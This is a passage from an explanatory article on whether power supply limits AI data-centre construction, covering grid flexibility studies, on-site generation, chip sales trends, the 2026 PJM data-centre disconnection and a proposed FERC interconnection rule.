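Lacey also repeated a claim that 40% of the data centres announced for 2026 had not started construction. At the construction speeds Epoch measures, a large campus without a foundation in April had little chance of opening that year. But these projects may be late rather than cancelled, and the claim doesn't include the reasons for the delay. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes a stronger claim, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 is cancelled, and says its own forecasts, which it sells, already include the delays. Its analysts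 Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) do write in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid serves most American data centres today but can't add capacity fast enough for the largest buyers.

Worldwide sales of AI chips show no sudden stop. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI links that surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100, so the slower growth since then need not reflect a power shortage. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. The figures count chips when companies sell them, so they include Nadella's unplugged ones, and they can't show how fast sales would have grown with more electricity. Still, 2.5-fold annual growth is some evidence that the industry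 has not hit its limit.

Money, rather than power, could become the limit on building. Epoch found in June 2026 that capital spending by five big technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A later case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### DeepSeek, Koomey and the forecasts

The power shortage might not last if AI comes to need less power. DeepSeek seemed to prove this was possible in January 2025 with a model that, by Lacey's account, needed a tenth of the usual energy. Lacey replied that cheaper models would spread more widely, which economists call the rebound effect or the Jevons paradox. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, people would have to use AI ten times as much for electricity use to hold steady.

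Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, doubted that anyone could assume this. Soon afterwards he appeared on *Catalyst*, another Latitude Media podcast, hosted by Shayle Kann. Koomey said rebound effects usually cancel 10 to 20% of a saving, as when people drive a little more because their car uses less fuel. If AI had a 20% rebound, it would lose a fifth of DeepSeek's 90% saving, and electricity use would still fall by 72%. Koomey thought the industry was in effect claiming infinite demand for its product, and that people should argue about that claim directly.

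Koomey had seen an earlier scare around 2000, when widely quoted forecasts had computers using half of America's electricity within ten years. The forecasters put computers' share at the time at 13%, but Koomey and his colleagues at Berkeley Lab calculated 3%. Data centres' electricity use did double between 2000 and 2005. But from 2010 to 2018 their computing output grew sixfold while their electricity use rose only 6%, so the electricity used per unit of computing fell by about 82%. He considered a similar path reasonable for AI, with a few years of fast growth followed by much slower growth.

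Lacey's reply about demand has held so far, for more than a year and a half. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chip sales also kept growing after DeepSeek. Koomey, however, thinks nobody can forecast computing more than a few years ahead.

Lacey's criticism of the forecasts has held up better. In 2024 the International Energy Agency published two estimates of how much electricity data centres had used in 2022, and the first was 50% higher than the second. He said that people forecasting AI's future demand often just take Nvidia's sales plans and calculate how much electricity the chips would use. A forecast made this way can't show that power will run out before chips do, because it assumes that the chips will be delivered and plugged in.

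Koomey also expected a real power shortage to make engineers more careful. He said that when Steven Chu directed Berkeley Lab, the supercomputer team wanted a machine that would draw 40 megawatts. Chu told them the lab didn't have that much, and they came back with one that needed 16 or 18.

AI companies are also getting more computing from each megawatt. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, which implies about 43% more computing per megawatt annually, although different sites may hold the two records. If new chips everywhere improved at that rate, the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing sold would require the amount of new power to grow about 1.75-fold a year. That is slower than the chip figures suggest, but the amount needed would still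 double about every 15 months.

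## Can AI companies get around the limits?

A utility may need five to ten years to build the power plants and lines for a big new customer, while AI companies plan about two years ahead. The companies can try to avoid the wait by connecting to the existing grid and agreeing to use less power when it is full, or by generating electricity on site.

### Using more of the existing grid

Americans use only about half of their generating capacity over a year. *The Untapped Grid*, by Hledik, Lam and Peters (2026) of the consultancy Brattle, estimates what fuller use would be worth. It models a hypothetical utility with a peak of 3,000 megawatts that gains another 1,000 megawatts of demand. Half of the new demand comes from large customers such as data centres, and the rest from things like electric cars and heat pumps.

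If the utility builds new plants and lines for all the new demand, everyone's rates rise by 1.4%. If the large customers instead cover half their own demand at peak times, and the utility pays for 500 megawatts of batteries, managed car charging and similar measures, rates fall by 3.4%. Grid utilisation also rises from 43% to 53%, and new customers connect in one to five years instead of five to ten. Scaled up to the expected growth in national electricity sales, the saving is $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years.

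Hledik called the findings a "proof of concept", according to Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion*. The non-profit GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, whose founders include Google and Tesla, sponsored the study, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How Grid Efficiency Could Unlock up to US$170bn in Savings*. The model assumes that the utility pays only $50 a year for each kilowatt of flexible capacity because hyperscalers or battery owners cover much of the cost. Doubling that price reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

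Lacey said in a spring 2026 Latitude Media episode that Brattle had also found room for another 100 gigawatts. His own company's news story attributes that number to an earlier Duke University study. Janous told Lacey the figure seemed right because the Duke researchers had reached a similar answer, but both figures probably came from the same study.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, the Duke study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that serve 95% of the national peak. The researchers set a ceiling for each region at its highest summer and winter demand, reasoning that planners had already prepared for that much. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy above the ceiling, which the new customers would have to give up. The industry calls this curtailment. The researchers raised the load until curtailment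 reached a chosen share of the maximum energy the new customers could use in a year.

| Energy given up | New load the system could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The percentages are shares of annual energy, not time. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre runs at full power except for 100 hours a year, which is 1.1% of the time (100 ÷ 8,760). If it shuts down completely in those hours, it also loses 1.1% of its annual energy. But the grid rarely needs a complete shutdown. In the 0.25% case, the lost energy equals about 22 hours at full power, spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about 26%. With cuts of that size for 100 hours, the data centre would lose only 0.3% of its annual energy.

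### Would a gigawatt campus cut its demand?

Golin isn't convinced that campuses of one to three gigawatts should adjust their power use to the needs of the grid. In a January 2026 Latitude Media episode, she said her colleagues at Google first moved computing around to use cleaner power, then began cutting demand during Europe's energy crisis. They did it all manually, and people worked on Christmas Eve to turn down servers. She also argued that AI chips lose value so quickly that no payment would make it logical to stop training. Lacey had just made much the same point about companies trying to get the most from chips that last two years.

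In an interview with Roberts (2026), *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, Shah said that a one-gigawatt data centre can cost up to $50 billion with its chips and brings in about $12 billion a year. That revenue comes to roughly $1,370 for every megawatt-hour, so a grid operator would have to pay many times the usual price of power to make it worthwhile for the data centre to stop running.

Golin is therefore probably right about a data centre that already has a full connection. But for one still waiting, shutting down for 100 hours a year would cost about $137 million in revenue, while waiting another year would cost $12 billion. Batteries could also keep the chips running. At the $800 a kilowatt Shah has quoted for four-hour batteries, backing up the whole gigawatt would cost $800 million. Golin called the amount of storage a two-gigawatt campus would need "insane", and Shah replied that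 it was also needed.

She would rather see data centres pay homes and businesses to use less. But this is where location becomes a problem.

### Spare capacity in the wrong place

In the spring episode, Lacey raised an objection with his guests, which he credited to the researcher Xiao Wang. A one-gigawatt data centre connects at one point on the network, and cutting a gigawatt of demand somewhere else may not free any capacity on the line that feeds it. Norris and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They did not model transmission, so their totals show how much power the system could generate for new customers, and the wires might deliver much less. They also ignored the reserve that planners keep above past peaks, which makes their estimate of generation somewhat cautious.

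Janous agreed with the objection and said it was why developers should choose sites carefully. A developer told to wait ten years may just have picked the wrong place. Cloverleaf first models how power flows through the transmission system, then finds points where a big customer could draw from it and studies which resources could help there.

Golin conceded less to the objection, which she thought people used as "sort of a cop-out" for not creating markets that would pay virtual power plants for their capacity. With good data, she said, a utility could find places where relief on the local network frees up transmission, perhaps one megawatt for every two megawatts of relief. Hledik and colleagues assume a worse rate, one megawatt for every four. In their model, 500 megawatts of batteries and flexible demand replace 450 megawatts of power plants but only 125 megawatts of transmission.

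The objection is strongest against the approach Golin prefers, because a home battery across the state may not relieve the line that serves a data centre. The data centre does relieve that line when it cuts its own demand.

Shah gives examples of utilities finding room for new demand. He said in the April 2026 live Latitude Media episode that the software company GridCare had found 480 megawatts that Portland General, an Oregon utility, didn't know it had, by combining data that the utility kept in separate systems. He told Roberts that this had cut a four-year wait to nine months. He also said that Minnesota residents rejected the gas plant that the utility Xcel proposed for a Google data centre, and Google worked out a plan with a bigger battery instead. Shah thinks the same methods could free 100,000 megawatts "next week", which is more than 200 times what GridCare found at Portland General.

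Utilities have a reason to go slowly. Brattle's hypothetical utility earns $390 million a year if it uses the grid more fully and $435 million if it builds everything new. Janous tells utilities that they make money in the long run from growth in demand, and that cheaper fixes let them accept more customers.

### Engines and turbines on site

Dylan Patel, chief executive of SemiAnalysis, thinks generating equipment is easy to find. In a clip that Lacey played in San Francisco, he suggested medium-speed engines, which work much like diesel engines, and large cargo ship engines. He also said car production was falling, so manufacturers could convert their spare capacity to make power for data centres. He said each of these sources could supply "tens of gigawatts" and together they could supply hundreds, through supply chains much simpler than those for chips. Lacey linked this to a second argument,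 that data centres should stay off the grid entirely.

Besides saying the country is short of wires, Shah raised engineering objections. He said demand from AI training can jump between 20% and 80% of its maximum five times a minute, much faster than a turbine can follow. He told Roberts that turbine shafts meant to last seven years were failing in ten months, and that the lithium batteries placed between the turbines and the servers to absorb the swings were wearing out in five or six months. Companies therefore installed about 50% more capacity than they needed, he said, so they could keep running with a third of their turbines broken. Shah named no site where this had happened, so the ten-month figure is hard to check.

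Golin called the mixture of engines a "Frankenstein" approach. She thought a company could probably get enough power from it but would struggle to match the engines to such erratic demand. If 10% or 20% of the engines failed, the operator would immediately have to cut training by the same amount, and she said nobody had fully worked out how to do that.

Even a wastefully large gas plant might be worth buying. At Black's price of $2,500 a kilowatt, a 1.5-gigawatt plant for a one-gigawatt site would cost $3.75 billion, less than 8% of Shah's figure of $50 billion.

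Black described other worries in his on-stage Latitude Media interview. He wanted to know how much more an off-grid data centre would pay for power than one on the grid, and how its owner would prove the plant was reliable. He also asked who would bear the loss if a gas plant failed and stopped a data centre worth ten times as much. When he raised these questions at a conference of state regulators, people from the utilities laughed and told him that was why data centres would never go off-grid. Black, who was developing ten gas plants himself, thought the utilities were fooling themselves if they expected hyperscalers to wait seven years for PJM to plan new lines.

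Shah thought lenders would stop most of these projects. He told Lacey that the major financing companies in New York had said they would not fund a data centre that stayed off the grid for two years or more. Roberts named X and Meta as companies building their own gas plants, and someone paid for the broken turbines Shah described. These examples don't show whether Shah was right about lenders, because a site with its own plant may also have a grid connection, and a company as rich as Meta can build without a lender.

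Golin's evidence is harder to square with a general refusal by lenders. She said in the spring that makeshift on-site plants were getting 15-year contracts and that developers could finance them in the short run. She expects companies to build very large off-grid data centres and connect them to the grid later. Some lenders may well have told Shah what he reports, but he named none of them, and his flat "no" to a significant number of off-grid sites goes further than his evidence.

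### Can data centres bring down the grid?

Shah was just as worried about data centres that do connect. He argued that their owners employ too few people who understand the grid, and that a gigawatt of demand could drop off because somebody ended a training run with no other work ready. He said that two gigawatts of data centres had recently tripped off in Loudoun County, Virginia, and almost taken the whole grid down. Lacey told him the fear of a collapse "feels way overblown", but accepted his point about broken turbines with no spare parts, which he called "a serious risk".

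On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid after a routine fault on a transmission line. The grid's protective equipment had cleared the fault correctly, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026). McLaughlin's *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (2026) reported that day that the disconnection was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history and that sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Lights flickered but nobody lost power, and the system settled in about 11 minutes, according to Сизов's *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (2026).

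Lacey was right that the grid would survive, at least this time. But the largest disconnection on record followed an ordinary fault, so "way overblown" looks too relaxed. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) links the disconnection to a 2024 event that NERC investigated, so PJM had some warning.

The cause also differed from the one Shah described. When the voltage fluctuated, the data centres switched to backup power to protect themselves, which took thousands of megawatts of demand off the grid within about half a minute. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Grid operators want data centres that can disconnect on request, but they have to balance supply and demand from second to second, and they are left with far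 too much power when many data centres disconnect without warning.

### What speed is worth

A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay $1.31 billion for power at $150 a megawatt-hour, compared with $876 million at $100. If Shah is right that it earns $12 billion a year, opening two weeks sooner brings in enough revenue to cover the difference for a year.

Golin said that price doesn't matter for customers who can get electricity before 2028. But over 30 years, the extra $50 a megawatt-hour adds up to $13.1 billion, as much as the top of Black's range for the cost of the building. Janous doubts that many customers would agree to pay that, and said a company shouldn't use a plant that lasts 40 years to cover a two-year gap. Batteries and flexible connections suit a short gap better, if the utility will accept them.

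### Modest improvements and moonshots

Lacey complains that "electro bros" skip this kind of work. He said they have never built a project or taken part in a utility rate case. He was "here for moonshots" such as fusion and small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. But he asked what companies were neglecting over the next three or four years while they waited seven or ten for a breakthrough. He pointed to transmission lines, faster connections and small gains in capacity across the whole system. He said a 10% improvement "deployed at massive scale" would make a difference now.

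His co-hosts gave him good reasons to doubt the timing of nuclear power. Shah said that the 9,000 workers trained on the Vogtle reactors in Georgia had left to build data centres, and that utilities would not risk their finances on another large plant. Golin said a reactor needs a partner who will stay for ten years, much longer than any hyperscaler plans ahead. She was sure that companies would eventually build small reactors and fusion plants, but said the question was what would happen before then.

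The weak point in Lacey's case is that modest improvements are also hard to arrange. Janous observed in the spring that virtual power plants are physically easy to install, unlike giant power stations, but that few markets pay for their capacity. Shah gave an example from North Carolina, where solar farms could add batteries at sites that already have grid connections, but Duke Energy would have to approve before a data centre could count those batteries as its own contribution.

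### The federal proposal

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to consider a rule to speed up grid connections for large customers that agree to cut their demand or build next to a controllable power plant. The rule would require utilities to finish connection studies for these customers within 60 days, according to Catalyst's *Unpacking DOE's proposal to transform data center interconnection* (2025). It would also give the federal government authority over a process that states have traditionally run.

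Lacey described the 60 days that month as a "shot clock" for connecting to the grid. This overstates the proposal, since a customer may still wait years for equipment after a study ends. Golin told him in the same Latitude Media episode that she liked much of the policy but found it too narrow, because it rewarded flexibility at the data centre but not what other customers could offer. It also made data centres pay for all network upgrades without requiring a check for cheaper alternatives. Shah was delighted to see the administration take on the utilities. He thought its supporters imagined gas plants at every site but would end up with batteries.

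Wright's directive only began the rulemaking process. When Shah discussed it with Roberts in April 2026, he described what Wright had asked for and mentioned no rule in force. Even a finished rule would probably not have helped Black with the Texas study he had been waiting two years for, because most of the state's grid is outside FERC's authority.
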